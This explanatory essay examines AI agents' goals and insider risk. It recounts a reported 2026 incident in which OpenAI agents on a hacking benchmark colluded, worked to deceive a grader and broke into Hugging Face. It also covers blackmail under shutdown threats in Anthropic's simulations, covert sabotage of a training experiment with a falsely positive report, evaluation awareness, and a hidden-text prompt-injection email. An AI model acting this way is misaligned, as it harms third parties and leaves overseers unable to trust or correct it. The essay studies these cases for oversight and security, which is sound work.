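### The role-player

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role play with large language models*, propose that a chatbot plays a character, but that there is no actor with his own aims behind it. A language model could continue text by all sorts of people. The conversation so far determines which characters would fit, and each new sentence narrows them further.

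"Role Play with Large Language Models" uses the game of twenty questions to compare models with people. A person thinks of an object and sticks to it, but a model need not settle on one. It can give answers that are consistent with its earlier ones and, when asked to reveal the object, name one that fits them all. If someone reruns that last step, the model may name a different object.

On this account, an apparent wish belongs to the character and lasts only as long as the text supports it. We would then expect the same model to show different aims in different settings, follow familiar storylines, and change course when another speaker in the text urges it to.

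Reinforcement learning is the main difficulty for the role-play account. It strengthens whatever actions earn a reward, including ones that resemble nothing in human writing, so an agent could acquire aims that persist when it is given a different role. Shanahan and colleagues also largely accept a practical objection, that an agent with real tools can do real harm even if it is only playing a character.

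### What happened in July 2026

OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. In each task, the agent gets a program with a known flaw and must retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, using only that flaw. OpenAI intended the agents to work in isolation.

Many of the tasks were impossible because the specified flaw didn't lead to the flag. Wijk and colleagues, the investigators from METR and Redwood Research, cite an estimate by ExploitGym's designers that 30% to 40% were impossible. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) adds that no model had given a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%. The two figures needn't conflict, since agents may have reached the flag in some impossible tasks by a forbidden route.

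On 8 July an agent with an impossible task discovered that it could leave messages for other agents in a shared internal service, and asked for help. About 1,200 agents used this message board over the next five days. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed were among the 198 that no model had solved, so an unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to come up as a solved one.

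Within hours, the agents could produce the correct flag for any task without attempting it. But they had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym and concluded that a grader would check the record of their actions and fail any agent that hadn't used the specified flaw. They spent the following days on joint projects to learn how this grader worked and to deceive it.

The attack on Hugging Face grew out of those projects. Agents broke into its servers on 11 July to look for clues about the scoring, and about 700 took part. Of the 533 agents active on the board during that period, more than 90% joined quickly. Most of them stopped running at the same moment early on 12 July, probably because of an outside event, and Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day. OpenAI did not connect its own agents with the attack until 20 July.

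The agents were trying to deceive a check that OpenAI's version of the test never included. That version only compared the flag with the right answer, so any agent that had the flag could have passed by submitting it on the first night.

### How the investigators know

Nearly everything known about the agents' reasoning comes from Wijk and colleagues, who investigated seven questions under terms agreed with OpenAI. OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the data dates from 7 July or later. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives 7 July as the starting date. The agreement excluded how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and what happened after 13 July, when agents took over part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure.

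OpenAI could redact anything that wasn't already public. It allowed Wijk and colleagues to publish only thirty passages of the agents' raw reasoning, so many others are paraphrases, and it removed some details about how it trained the main model. The investigators state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted. METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. The investigators acknowledge that, while drafting, they considered the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in.

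The six days on site were split between three visits. In *Ajeya Cotra – Inside the OpenAI agent swarm that hacked Hugging Face* (2026), an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Cotra says the initial transcripts covered only about 30% of the agents on the board. The large joint projects and the sacrifices came to light on the third visit, after OpenAI supplied transcripts covering well over 90% of the board's activity.

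GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading. It often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, so the examples it picked may make the agents look more principled or better organised than they were. Sol was also one of the models that took part in the attack, and the investigators doubt they would have noticed if it had misled them.

Sol accounted for about 5% of the agents involved. The rest were copies of one research model, which OpenAI calls a "highly persistent internal model" and never intended to release. The investigators couldn't run it themselves, and OpenAI has since locked its weights away. With seven hundred attackers, we can be fairly certain how this model behaved in this situation, but because they came from only two models, they are much weaker evidence about other models.

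OpenAI's own account offers a partial check on the investigators' findings. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, complains that OpenAI's technical report contains essentially none of the models' reasoning word for word. OpenAI's accompanying blog post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), does quote some, and the post agrees with the investigators on most points.

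### What the agents were after

Wijk and colleagues had an AI classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason found in the agent's written reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
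| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program under attack | 25 |
| Helping peers or the collective | 21 |

When the AI picked one main reason for each agent, it chose understanding the scorer for about 60% and finding solutions or earlier attempts for about 30%, but the investigators didn't have time to inspect these labels closely. OpenAI's technical report instead describes the attack as an attempt to steal solutions. Understanding the scorer is the more convincing motive, since the agents already had the flags, and OpenAI's blog post also describes agents that carried on because of what they thought the grader would check.

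Saying that the agents "thought" this already takes Dennett's stance, and here the stance works very well. If an agent wants to pass and believes that a strict grader will read its record, we would expect it to investigate the grader, look for ways to make a false solution appear genuine, and avoid coming across the flag too early. The agents did all of this. Those that had already seen the flag by a forbidden route called themselves "poisoned", because they expected the grader to fail them whatever they did next, and agents sometimes warned newcomers not to look. Their false belief about the grader explains why they didn't submit the correct answer they had, whereas somebody who knew only that they had it and that OpenAI had trained them to earn rewards would have predicted that they would.

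It may seem that a good optimiser wouldn't spend days deceiving a check that didn't exist. But suppose an agent believes there is a probability q that the check exists, and that further work has a chance f of getting a false solution past it. Its chance of passing is then:

- if it submits the flag now: 1 − q
- if it works on and submits later: (1 − q) + q × f

With q at 90% and f at 5%, continuing to work raises the chance of passing from 10% to 14.5%. The agent loses nothing by waiting as long as it can still submit the flag at the end. A person would also weigh several days of tedious work, the risk of prosecution and the harm to Hugging Face, and would probably stop. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the agents' persistence needn't have been irrational. A calculation that gives those drawbacks almost no weight would favour continuing. The agents did overlook the risk that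 a run could end before they submitted the flag. Most of their runs ended without warning on 12 July, probably before they had submitted anything.

The incident also suggests that the agents were pursuing the pass mark rather than a working exploit. Omohundro expected optimisers to avoid fooling themselves with counterfeit success. If these agents had wanted to exploit the program they were given, a faked exploit would have been worthless to them, yet they worked hard on fakes. Hundreds of agents divided up the work and kept at it for days, which is quite unlike the scattered errors that Hägele and colleagues found on long tasks.

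Agents also seem to have Omohundro's drive to acquire resources. Two-thirds of the sampled agents mentioned infrastructure or credentials, and Cotra points out that agents often wanted better internet access or wider knowledge without a definite plan for using them. OpenAI also found that some agents stopped reasoning about their own task and looked for capabilities that might be useful to the group.

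However, training may have directly taught agents to seek more access. In one training task, an agent had to set the time shown on a social media post, but its tools could not do this. It took control of the machine it was running on, changed the time and received a reward. OpenAI found that such probing increased during a training run that contributed to the main model. An agent with that history might seek more access out of habit, much as GPT-5.1 used its calculator.

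Cotra thinks the agents' attack on Hugging Face came from both habit and planning. OpenAI's account suggests that training rewarded some of the behaviours involved, such as improvising message boards and trying to break out of a sandbox. But no agent had attacked Hugging Face during training, so training can't have rewarded the whole plan. Cotra compares this with people, who have instincts from evolution and a general ability to plan, which they can use to pursue a goal like becoming a senator.

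Patel asked Cotra why an agent would care about a test that could no longer affect its training. She replied that a model which made an effort only when it expected a reward would be useless to customers, and the developer would retrain it until it tried hard everywhere. If she is right, the agents were pursuing the sort of result that used to earn rewards rather than the reward itself, even when no reward was available.

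### Scruples without a whistle-blower

The agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that they were doing something they shouldn't. Wijk and colleagues looked for this in 10 to 30 transcripts and found strong evidence of it. They saw no case in which an agent concluded that hacking Hugging Face was part of its task. One agent wrote that the attack was outside the intended scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

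That is much closer to what Reason calls a violation than the invented bill data was, because the agent stated the rule before breaking it. Its written reasoning may not reflect what drove its behaviour, and nobody has published an analysis of the main model's internal activity. *The Hugging Face Incident* describes some evidence of this kind for a different model, Claude Mythos, which came across an answer key during a test. Anthropic was using a tool that translates a model's internal activity into words, and the translation showed Mythos considering how to cover its tracks.

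A few agents refused to take part or limited what they did. Wijk and colleagues describe one that refused because it considered the activity malicious. Another kept using stolen access but decided not to restart or delete running machines. OpenAI quotes agents that called the attack unethical and left, and reports that some took steps to stop a transfer of private data.

The oddest case occurred during a break-in at a company's servers. An agent wanted to email the owner of a private dataset and politely ask for access. It proposed this on the message board, where another agent vetoed it as social engineering (manipulating a person to get past security). The first agent obeyed and did not send the email.

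Wijk and colleagues also had an AI search all the transcripts for agents that considered or tried alerting humans. It found three to six that considered it, and none of them pursued it. Some wrote that reporting wasn't their task or that there was no user to tell, although agents had internet access by then and could have emailed someone. Others raised their concerns on the message board instead. The search may have missed some cases, and the investigators' wording reflects this.

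Much of this looks like human behaviour. "Peers doing it" sounds like rationalisation, and also like groupthink, in which members of a close group put agreement ahead of their own doubts. In another case, an agent objected to causing "unauthorized real infrastructure harm" and paused. A second agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and carried on. People have done much the same when told to by someone who sounded confident. People also have selective scruples. For example, an employee who pads her expenses may never consider stealing from a colleague.

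Other details fit the human reading less well. Groupthink usually develops among people who know each other and fear being left out, but many of the agents that joined the attack had only recently found the board and had no friendships to lose. People who rationalise an act normally find a reason to see it as acceptable, such as that the company can afford it. The agent that cited its peers conceded that the attack was out of scope and continued without arguing that it was acceptable.

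The role-play account explains these details better. If the text so far determines the character, a confident "GO" from another speaker can turn a hesitant character into a compliant one within a few lines. Social engineering is a well-known kind of wrongdoing in cybersecurity writing, which may be why a polite email prompted an objection when less familiar steps did not. A commentator on LessWrong has similarly proposed that the agents lacked a firm boundary between self and other, so one agent's message became part of another's work.

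That proposal probably goes too far. Whatever was happening inside the agents, their behavior depended on keeping track of which agent was which. They chose names, guarded shared resources, complained when others ignored their requests, and compared their own prospects with those of the group. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some began signing their messages cryptographically to show who had written them. At least 19 agents set up such signatures.

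The strongest evidence for role play comes from a later OpenAI experiment, which the company describes as preliminary. OpenAI measured how often a model broke into infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks, first with the bare instructions used for research and then with the scaffold and system prompt (the standing instructions) that customers get. With the customer setup, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold. An employee would also behave differently under a clear written policy, but few people's willingness to commit a crime depends that much on how their instructions are worded.

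Patel suggested that the task's subject had influenced the agents' behavior, since a prompt about hacking might lead an agent to act like a hacker. Cotra doubts this. She cites a biology task, also reported by OpenAI, that was impossible because a tool was missing, and there too the agent broke out of its containment. She thinks impossibility mattered more, though the hacking theme may have led agents to the service where they found the board. To separate the two effects, the investigators would have had to rerun the experiment with other impossible tasks, which they couldn't do without the model.

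### Agents that ended their own runs

Some of the agents' projects needed volunteers for experiments that might ruin the volunteer's own task or end its run. In one, volunteers tried to find out how the scorer worked and tell the other agents. Patel compares them to soldiers in a surrounded platoon who offer to try an escape route so the others learn whether the enemy is guarding it.

In another project, agent KAM1196A agreed to an experiment that would almost certainly make it fail its own task if it went wrong, then asked for a two-hour delay. Another agent told KAM1196A that it was already poisoned and had nothing to lose, and that the result would save hundreds. KAM1196A wrote that its "gut" was against throwing away its remaining budget but that "continuity and fairness" were in favour, and it apparently went ahead. Agent 49903 had been the first to propose the experiments on the scorer,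 but when its own turn came, it estimated that the trial would help in fewer than 5% of cases and might carry a risk of more than 20%, and it withdrew minutes before submitting.

How much altruism this involves depends on what each agent had to lose. Let p be an agent's chance of passing its own task if it stays out, r the chance that the experiment ruins this, B the number of extra passes that the others can expect, and w the weight that the agent gives to another agent's pass compared with its own. It should take part if:

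w × B > r × p

Suppose a poisoned agent has a 2% chance of passing, and an experiment that is certain to destroy it would give the other agents two extra passes on average. It should volunteer if it cares about the others more than a hundredth as much as about itself. Now suppose a healthy agent has an 80% chance of passing, and the experiment has a 20% chance of ruining it and would give the others only 0.1 extra passes on average. It should volunteer only if it cares about the others more than 1.6 times as much as about itself. These figures are invented, but KAM1196A resembles the first agent and 49903 the second. Both decisions are consistent with a modest concern for others, and Cotra also stresses that the altruism had limits.

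A completely selfish agent would still not have volunteered, and the agents shared many discoveries that did not help with their own tasks. People would call this loyalty. OpenAI attributes it to training. It trains its models to delegate work and exchange information through an official collaboration tool, and it believes the habit spread to settings without the tool. In rare cases during training, agents improvised channels for helping each other, and training then reinforced the behaviour. Patel suggests that agents may have shared a reward, so that each gained when another succeeded, but this is speculation.

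The agents' loyalty could be real even though it came from training, since people also learn loyalty from how others treat them. But its origin does affect whom it covers. A loyal employee usually feels some obligation to the employer as well as to colleagues. These agents cooperated with other agents on unrelated tasks, while the people who had set the rules hardly appear in their reasoning. Even when the agents tried to deceive, they mostly targeted automated checks rather than people. As chatbots, the same models discuss people's families and feelings with some skill, so they evidently have the knowledge to take people into account but didn't use it here.

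The volunteers also help to test Omohundro's drive for self-protection. He argues that survival is only a means to a goal. If the goal is passes for the whole group, an agent with no prospects of its own should be willing to stop, and several were. One message asked a volunteer to accept "permadeath", a video game term for a character's permanent death. The volunteer would have lost only the rest of its budget and a slim chance of passing, and hundreds of other copies of the same model were still running.

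None of the three accounts explains all of the agents' behaviour. Dennett's stance predicts what they did about the scorer, the optimiser account explains their persistence and their interest in general-purpose access, and role play explains how easily a message or a system prompt could redirect them. The accounts are partly compatible, since the agents may have pursued goals quite competently within a role that their surroundings had largely set. People also behave differently at work and at home, but their conscience usually stays more consistent.

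### The dispute over human words

When Patel published an article about the incident, readers objected mainly that he had described the agents too much like people. Critics on forums have made several versions of this complaint. One critic argues that the agents have nothing like a human structure of motives, and that imagining one is as confused as denying that they have goals at all. Another complaint is that the most quoted lines are a tiny part of a huge record and were chosen with the help of a language model, so outsiders can't tell how typical they are.

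Cotra agrees that the agents' drives are in many ways alien, but she thinks it would be silly to avoid speaking of motives when an agent compares hypotheses about a grader and prepares backup plans. She attributes the agents' human way of talking to pretraining, which gave them concepts such as sacrifice and the collective.

Patel defends some human comparisons and warns against others. He likens the agents' training to an upbringing in a brutal military orphanage, to explain why a test that looks trivial to us could matter so much to them. But he thinks human intuition underestimates how far agents could cooperate. People compete partly because each has separate genes to pass on, whereas developers can train a group of agents together for the benefit of the whole. He quotes the biologist E. O. Wilson, who said of communism "Great idea, wrong species" with ants in mind.

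The critics are right that an agent that writes "Rational expected aggregate: sacrifice" may have picked up the tone of a war film without having anything like a soldier's feelings. But dropping all talk of goals would make the agents harder to predict, because the best explanation of their strangest behaviour is that they wanted to pass and had a false belief about the grader. Human terms work well for this kind of explanation, but they mislead when they bring in assumptions about people that nobody has checked for agents, such as that a few members of a large group will refuse to go along with the rest.

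Patel had made that assumption himself. Before the investigators published their findings, he doubted that AI systems could conspire, because a single system would end the scheme if it reported the others. This reasoning is sound for people. If each of 1,200 people independently had a 1% chance of reporting a crime, the chance that nobody would report it would be 0.99 to the power of 1,200, or about six in a million. But the sweep found no agent that had reported the others.

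People in groups aren't fully independent either, but these agents were nearly all copies of one model, with similar instructions and a shared message board. Patel now says that a crowd of such copies is "like one guy, really". If so, the agents' agreement shows little about social pressure. Each may have joined because that model would nearly always do so in that position, whether or not the others urged it to.

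## Trust and insider risk

An employer takes a risk when it gives a new bookkeeper access to its files and the power to make payments. It limits that risk with practices such as calling her previous employer and having someone else approve the payments. Many firms now give AI agents similar access and rely on similar practices. But each practice depends on some fact about people, and some of those facts don't hold for a workforce made up of copies of one model.

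### What makes someone an insider

In RUSI's *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI* (2025), Paul Martin and Sarah Mercer define an insider as a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways. They take trusting someone to mean giving them access to things one values. An insider exploits that access, or intends to, for unauthorised purposes. They argue that the definition also works for AI if "person" is replaced with "entity". Like people, AI systems are biased, say false things, can be manipulated and vary in trustworthiness.

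An AI agent can have access just as a person can, but it is harder to say that it betrays anyone, because betrayal suggests that the insider knew others trusted her. The US government's definition of an insider threat avoids this difficulty by covering harm done "wittingly or unwittingly", as Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) point out in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, a policy memo about AI models on classified networks. They conclude that the insider risk from such models can be "functionally indistinguishable" from that posed by people. This is fair as a claim about damage, since a leaked file does the same harm whoever leaked it. It doesn't follow that the same precautions will work on both, because most precautions have to act on the insider before any damage happens.

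Martin and Mercer sort these precautions into three groups. Pre-trust measures, such as screening job applicants, come before the employer grants access, and in-trust measures, such as monitoring, come afterwards. Foundations are capabilities, such as governance and risk management, that support the other two. Martin and Mercer think the same principles apply to AI, though they admit that many personnel security practices have little solid evidence behind them even for people.

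### Careless, manipulated and malicious insiders

Security specialists usually distinguish negligent insiders, who cause harm through carelessness or mistakes; manipulated insiders, whom an outsider has tricked; and malicious insiders, who intend harm. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cost of Insider Incidents Surges 20% to Nearly $20m*, citing a 2026 Ponemon Institute report for the security vendor DTEX, attributes 53% of losses to negligence, 27% to malice and 20% to employees who were "outsmarted". The dollar amounts in the same article work out at roughly 53%, 24% and 23%, and TechTarget's *Agentic AI's role in amplifying and creating insider risks* treats the original percentages as shares of incidents, but malice accounts for about a quarter in each case.

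Agents can resemble all three types. TechTarget reports a case described by Rob Juncker of the security company Mimecast, in which a firm gave marketing agents all its customer data and let them act without review. The agents emailed customer data to the wrong clients and copied competitors in on messages. This looks more like carelessness, by the agents and by whoever set them up, than "going rogue", as Juncker calls it. He also describes an email containing instructions, in white text on a white background, for any AI tool reading it to search the inbox for financial information and send it to an outside address. This is a prompt injection, text placed in material an agent reads in the hope that the agent will treat it as an instruction. It is the agent's version of a phishing email, although a person wouldn't see the text.

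Agents fit the malicious type of insider less well. Investigators of human insiders look for debts, grievances or payments from abroad, and an agent has none of these. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) compares a misaligned agent to an employee who has sincerely absorbed a slightly wrong version of the organisation's goals. Such an employee appears loyal, does valuable work and passes every audit until an unusual situation arises. The agents that attacked Hugging Face fit this description better than that of a thief, because they were trying to pass a test that OpenAI had given them.

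Surveys suggest that agents already appear regularly in incident records, though the best-known figure should be interpreted with caution. The security company Trellix surveyed 600 chief information security officers at companies with more than 1,000 employees. Help Net Security's *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* reports that 587 of those companies had an insider incident in the previous 12 months. On average, they attributed 43% of incidents to careless or accidental acts by employees and other trusted users, 29% to deliberate abuse by such users, and 28% to AI or autonomous systems.

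Trellix sells security products and so benefits if customers worry about AI insiders. The survey also didn't measure severity, so an agent that opened the wrong folder may count as much as an employee who sold the customer list. Khaleej Times' *UAE firms lose $2.88m a year to insider security incidents* (2026) gives the average cost for companies in the United Arab Emirates but doesn't divide it between people and AI. Some incidents also involve both. If an employee lends an agent her password and the agent leaks a file, a company could blame either of them. Definitions of an insider vary as well. In the Trellix survey, 78% of respondents included AI agents and machine identities in their definition of insider risk, whereas only 19% of those in the Ponemon report classed agents as equivalent to human insiders. The 28% is therefore good evidence that security chiefs see agents as a common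 source of incidents, but hardly any evidence that agents cause 28% of the harm.

### Blackmail in simulated companies

The most discussed evidence that agents might act like malicious insiders is *Agentic Misalignment*, a study Anthropic published in June 2025. Anthropic gave 16 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and other developers the job of handling email at fictional companies. The models could read sensitive messages and send their own without anyone's approval. In the main scenario, nobody suggests doing anything harmful, but the model reads emails showing that a manager is about to shut it down and that the same manager is having an affair.

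*Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash then threatened to reveal the affair 96% of the time, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 79%. In a more extreme scenario, most models were willing to cancel an emergency alert that would have saved an executive's life.

In other versions of Anthropic's test, many models resorted to blackmail even when the company in the scenario was replacing them only for performance reasons and their goals didn't conflict with its own, according to The Decoder. Models mostly behaved safely when they faced neither a threat nor a conflict of goals. In another scenario, every model with a goal such as protecting American interests passed company plans to a friendly competitor at least sometimes. Written rules, including one against using people's private affairs as leverage, reduced the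 harmful behaviour but didn't end it. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed much more often when it thought the situation was real than when it suspected a test.

Critics objected that the set-up was artificial. The model learns of the shutdown and the affair together, the man having the affair is also the one planning the shutdown, and the model has no milder option. Anthropic conceded most of this, writing that it had forced models to choose between failure and harm, that real workplaces offer more options, and that the emergency-alert scenario was "extremely contrived". It says such tests are meant to find the most worrying things a model might do if it had the chance, however unlikely that chance is, and not to estimate how often agents blackmail people. Others add that a model should refuse to blackmail anyone even when no good alternative exists.

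That reply seems right, but it limits what an employer can learn from the 96%. The figure shows that in mid-2025 nobody could rely on a model's refusal as the last safeguard, but it doesn't help predict how many agents in an accounts department will blackmail someone this year. Anthropic also didn't test people with the same inbox, so there is no human baseline. Few people would probably have chosen blackmail, although they would also have had to consider the risk of prison.

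Newer models do much better. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why*, no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has resorted to blackmail in this test. *From 8B to Frontier*, an outside study of 22 models from nine developers, also found that the problem had largely disappeared from the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models.

A longer technical account by Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), also called *Teaching Claude Why*, explains what they think went wrong with Claude 4. Nearly all its safety training consisted of ordinary chats without tools. When the model was used as an agent, it fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story, and did what AIs in such stories tend to do. In a related test, a Claude model behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. This fits the role-play account of agents' goals quite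 well.

They first tried training the model on about 10,000 scenarios that resembled the tests, all with well-behaved answers. The average rate of misbehaviour on three tests fell only from 22% to 15%. When the answers also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%. But training on near-copies of a test lowered the measured rate without making the model behave better on other audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of two released models trained this way, hardly ever blackmailed but still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 did. A different kind of training, in which the model advises users who face ethical dilemmas of their own, worked about as well on the tests with a small fraction of the data, and it worked better elsewhere.

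Researchers still find new kinds of misconduct when they test agents in new scenarios. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a deliberate search for misconduct in simulated workplaces. In one simulation, an agent at an AI company objects to a training experiment, and its project leader overrules it. In this role, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced a file the experiment needed with one full of zeros. The experiment then ran normally but changed nothing, and Gemini reported that the experiment had gone well. Gemini interfered without permission in 19 of 20 runs and hid the interference in 11. Ten of the other eleven models never hid anything, though most of them sometimes blocked or altered the experiment openly.

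In this simulation, the agent had nothing to gain for itself. It resembled an employee who sabotages a project on principle. Employers find such people hard to spot because they may have no debts and an excellent record.

### Vetting and probation

Vetting works on people because their record helps predict how they will behave, and they can't easily change it. A candidate knows when she is being interviewed and behaves accordingly, so a careful employer also checks her references and criminal record, which cover times when she wasn't trying to impress that employer. A newly trained model has no such record. Its developer's tests are like interviews, and a customer has little other evidence until others have used the model for a while.

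*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It weakens vetting because a model that behaves well only when it notices a test will look safer than it is. In September 2025, Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, a joint project with OpenAI, compared an early and a late version of a model from an experimental OpenAI training run that used reinforcement learning to improve capabilities and included no safety training. The share of test answers in which the model's written reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test rose from 2.0% in the early version to 20.6% in the late one.

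Apollo and OpenAI also trained two released models, o3 and o4-mini, not to break rules covertly. Covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. But both models also mentioned being tested more often after the training, and further experiments on o3 showed that thinking about being tested reduced covert actions. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the models behaving better because they thought they were being tested. At that time the models often misjudged what a test was for, so they weren't yet skilled at adapting their behaviour to it.

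Apollo Research's *Scheming research* page reports that Meta's Muse Spark, which Apollo assessed in May 2026, had the highest rate of evaluation awareness Apollo had seen. Counting how often models mention being tested also misses any model that notices a test without writing so. To get around this, Anthropic suppressed the internal activity associated with evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the model's blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7%, according to Lynch and colleagues. That is far below the earlier 96%, so most of the improvement seems to be real, but the 0% score had concealed some tendency to blackmail.

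Models don't always behave better when they suspect a test. In the sabotage simulation, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test. It covertly sabotaged the experiment in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8. These runs are too few to tell whether suspecting a test made sabotage more or less likely.

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* goes further and claims that no test before deployment can detect an agent that seems loyal but has slightly wrong goals. This is true only because the survey defines such an agent as one that passes the tests. A better search may find the situation in which it fails, as Lynch and colleagues did with several models. But passing is weak evidence of how an agent will behave in situations nobody thought to test. On 9 July 2026, Apollo Research reported no evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol posed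 a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than comparable models. Two days later, copies of Sol were among the agents that broke into Hugging Face. The break-in doesn't contradict Apollo's finding, which only compared Sol with other models, but an employer who took the finding as a guarantee of good conduct would have been badly misled.

Probation deals with some of the weaknesses of interviews. Most people can't keep up an act for six months, and the person who passes probation is the same person who stays on. An agent doesn't get tired of acting, if it is acting, and each session may start without any memory of the last. Its probation is better understood as a sample of its behaviour, and the size of the sample can be worked out. Suppose an agent completes n tasks without doing anything harmful. The highest rate of harmful acts, p, that would still produce such a clean record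 5% of the time is given by:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, or roughly p = 3/n when n is large

The sabotage simulation ran each model 20 times, which gives a p of about 14%, so a model that committed no covert sabotage in those runs could still commit it fairly often. With 3,000 clean runs, p falls to 0.1%. A bookkeeper who makes 3,000 entries during her probation may make about as many in the next six months, so a clean record is reassuring. But a firm that gives its agents 50,000 tasks a month could still see 50 harmful acts a month at a rate of 0.1%.

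An employer can easily put the same model in the same difficult situation thousands of times, then change one detail and run the whole test again. No one could test a person this way, because she would remember the earlier attempts. This repeatability is the biggest advantage of vetting an agent, provided that the tests look enough like real work.

Model updates weaken both vetting and probation. A person changes slowly and often shows signs of it, such as new debts or a falling-out with her manager, but a developer can replace the model behind an agent overnight while the agent keeps its name, login and permissions. After Apollo Research and OpenAI trained o4-mini against covert behaviour, its rate of covert actions fell from 8.7% to 0.3%, then rose to 0.8% after further training in skills such as coding. The blackmail results show that updates can also bring large improvements. Either way,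 the employer vetted a different model from the one now doing the work. Pistillo and colleagues recommend validating an AI model's reliability continually, rather than only once when the government buys it. Because a model changes on a definite date, an employer who knows the date can repeat the tests before the new version starts.

### Contracts and penalties

A contract tells an employee what she may do and what happens if she does something else. The threat works because she has something to lose. In the simplest model of deterrence, somebody who could gain G from a fraud, with a chance q of being caught and a loss L if that happens, will hold back when:

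q × L > G

If an agent loses nothing by being caught, even certain detection won't deter it. Google DeepMind's *GDM AI Control Roadmap* (2026) acknowledges that fear of losing a job or facing legal action doesn't apply to AI agents, and that defences that relied on it need replacing.

Threats can even backfire. In *Agentic Misalignment*, the prospect of replacement prompted the blackmail. In another simulation by Lynch and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro was handling a company's cybersecurity and had installed measures without permission. When it learned that it could lose the right to make changes as a result, it deleted files. Fear of punishment also leads some people to cover their tracks, but it deters many others from misbehaving at all. There is no good evidence that threats deter agents in this way.

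The other half of a contract, which sets out what the employee may do, does influence agents. Written rules reduced blackmail in a 2025 experiment, and the instructions that OpenAI's customers receive sharply cut break-ins in the company's later one. But an agent responds to such a text as an instruction, so the text has to cover the situation that arises, whereas an employee who finds a gap in her contract usually knows that her employer would still object to theft.

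Penalties still influence the people who choose, build and supervise agents. According to Help Net Security, 69% of the security chiefs surveyed by Trellix worry about their own liability for insider incidents.

### Monitoring against a normal pattern

Security teams often detect human insiders by a change in habits, such as logging in at three in the morning or opening files unrelated to their work. In a sponsored post published by ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, the training company QA argues that most security programmes assume staff who work fairly predictable hours, stay within known roles and can explain their actions. Agents work at any hour, and the same agent may do accounts one minute and edit a website the next.

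In Juncker's other example in TechTarget, an employee gave an agent his own credentials so that it could collect research data. The agent then copied the organisation's entire document store to an outside storage account. Security tools eventually detected more requests than a person could make. The requests stood out partly because the account belonged to a person, and the same volume from an account known to belong to an agent might have seemed normal.

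A security team can learn what is normal for an agent, which should be easier for an agent that does one repetitive job than for a general assistant. But each model update may change what is normal, and security teams have less experience with agents than with people. Martin and Mercer note that specialists already struggle to find reliable early signs of trouble in people, and that knowing what to look for in AI is even harder.

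Agents' records make up for some of this. A scaffold can log every action an agent takes, along with any reasoning it writes. Employers can't collect comparable records on staff, and in many places the law would forbid it. In the Trellix survey, 46% of respondents mentioned privacy, legal and compliance limits on monitoring, the most common barrier to detecting insiders. An agent's logged reasoning can reveal intentions that it doesn't report. Before Gemini sabotaged the training experiment, it wrote that cancelling the job would alert its colleagues, so it should "intervene subtly". Its report to the team mentioned none of this, but anyone who read the reasoning would have quickly found out.

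Martin and Mercer expect AI insiders to be harder to find than human ones because AI agents can take in more information and learn how to avoid detection. For now, agents often write down what they are hiding, but this may not last and was never completely reliable. The agent that invented figures for unreadable bills did not mention doing so in its reasoning. Somebody also has to read the logs. OpenAI had records of the Hugging Face attack from the start but took more than a week to connect the attack with its own agents.

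Investigators can also question an agent, as they would an employee. In the sabotage simulation, the project leader asked Gemini whether the experiment had used the approved file, and Gemini admitted that it had not. In another run, it planned its confession so that news of a rogue agent would start an investigation and stop the project. An agent's confession is therefore worth checking, but direct questions take very little effort and evidently reveal facts that a routine report omits.

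### Separation of duties and peer reporting

Many firms require one person to prepare a payment and another to approve it. A thief then needs an accomplice, and asking a colleague to join a fraud is risky because most would refuse and some would report it. The rule therefore depends on people differing in their honesty and interests.

Two copies of a model tend to make the same errors, so a false invoice that gets past one will probably get past the other, even if neither knows that the other exists. The problem grows when agents can communicate. The *GDM AI Control Roadmap* warns that AI agents could collude on a much larger scale than people, which would strain any control that relies on several parties.

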